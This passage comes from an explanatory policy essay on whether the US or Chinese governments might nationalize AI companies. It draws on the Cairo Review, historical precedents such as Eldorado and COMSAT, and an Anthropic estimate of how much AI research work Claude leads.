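Congress has at least considered stronger measures. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions possible nationalization in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It treats this as early contingency planning and predicts that the government will move in stages, starting with information about new models, then conditions on their use, then close integration with military and intelligence work. It predicts outright nationalization only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes.

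### China's different starting point

China's government already has many of the powers that American officials are improvising. Companies must register their models, and the state can influence these companies through Communist Party channels, data rules, government purchases and access to computing. State-owned companies are also building large computing centers. In the peacetime column for China, regulation belongs first, and state-owned facilities that private developers use probably belong second.

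The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it makes formal nationalization less necessary. It says harsher measures could follow if an indispensable company resisted the government, a war over Taiwan broke out, or American companies reached a dangerous level of capability first. Even then, the government would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions. A Chinese takeover would face fewer legal obstacles than an American one, so it could happen faster if steering failed.

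A state takeover of AI companies in either the United States or China would also strengthen the case for one in the other country. Chinese analysts already see Anthropic's work with the NSA as evidence that American AI companies serve the state, while many American analysts regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalized.

### Where AI may not fit the record

AI develops faster than most earlier technologies. Canada took all of Eldorado's shares about 18 months after deciding on public ownership, and COMSAT first sold stock almost two years after Kennedy signed the law that created it. The appeals court ruled on Anthropic's designation seven months after the government announced it, and by then the company had introduced newer models. Slow procedures could leave officials regulating products that no longer matter, and could also push them toward emergency powers, which a president can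 use at once.

AI is hard to divide into military and civilian parts because it has so many uses. The government could keep control of uranium enrichment and let utilities own reactors, but the same AI model may write software, answer medical questions and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Taking over AI to control its dangerous uses would therefore also put the government in charge of a service that businesses across the economy rely on. That should make officials reluctant, though the range of uses also gives more agencies a reason to want influence.

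No earlier technology in the comparison could do much of the research needed to improve itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If the trend continues, it could weaken two of the conditions that have protected private technology companies.

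A government that seizes an AI company depends on skilled people who can leave, as the navy's codebreakers did. If the company's models did most of its research, resignations would do less damage, so the government would gain more from seizing it.

The other condition is competition, including the second suppliers that the armed forces required for chips. If a small lead in automated research let one AI developer pull far ahead, neither the government nor other customers would have an alternative supplier. The telephone monopolies that European governments took over would then be a closer comparison than the chip industry.
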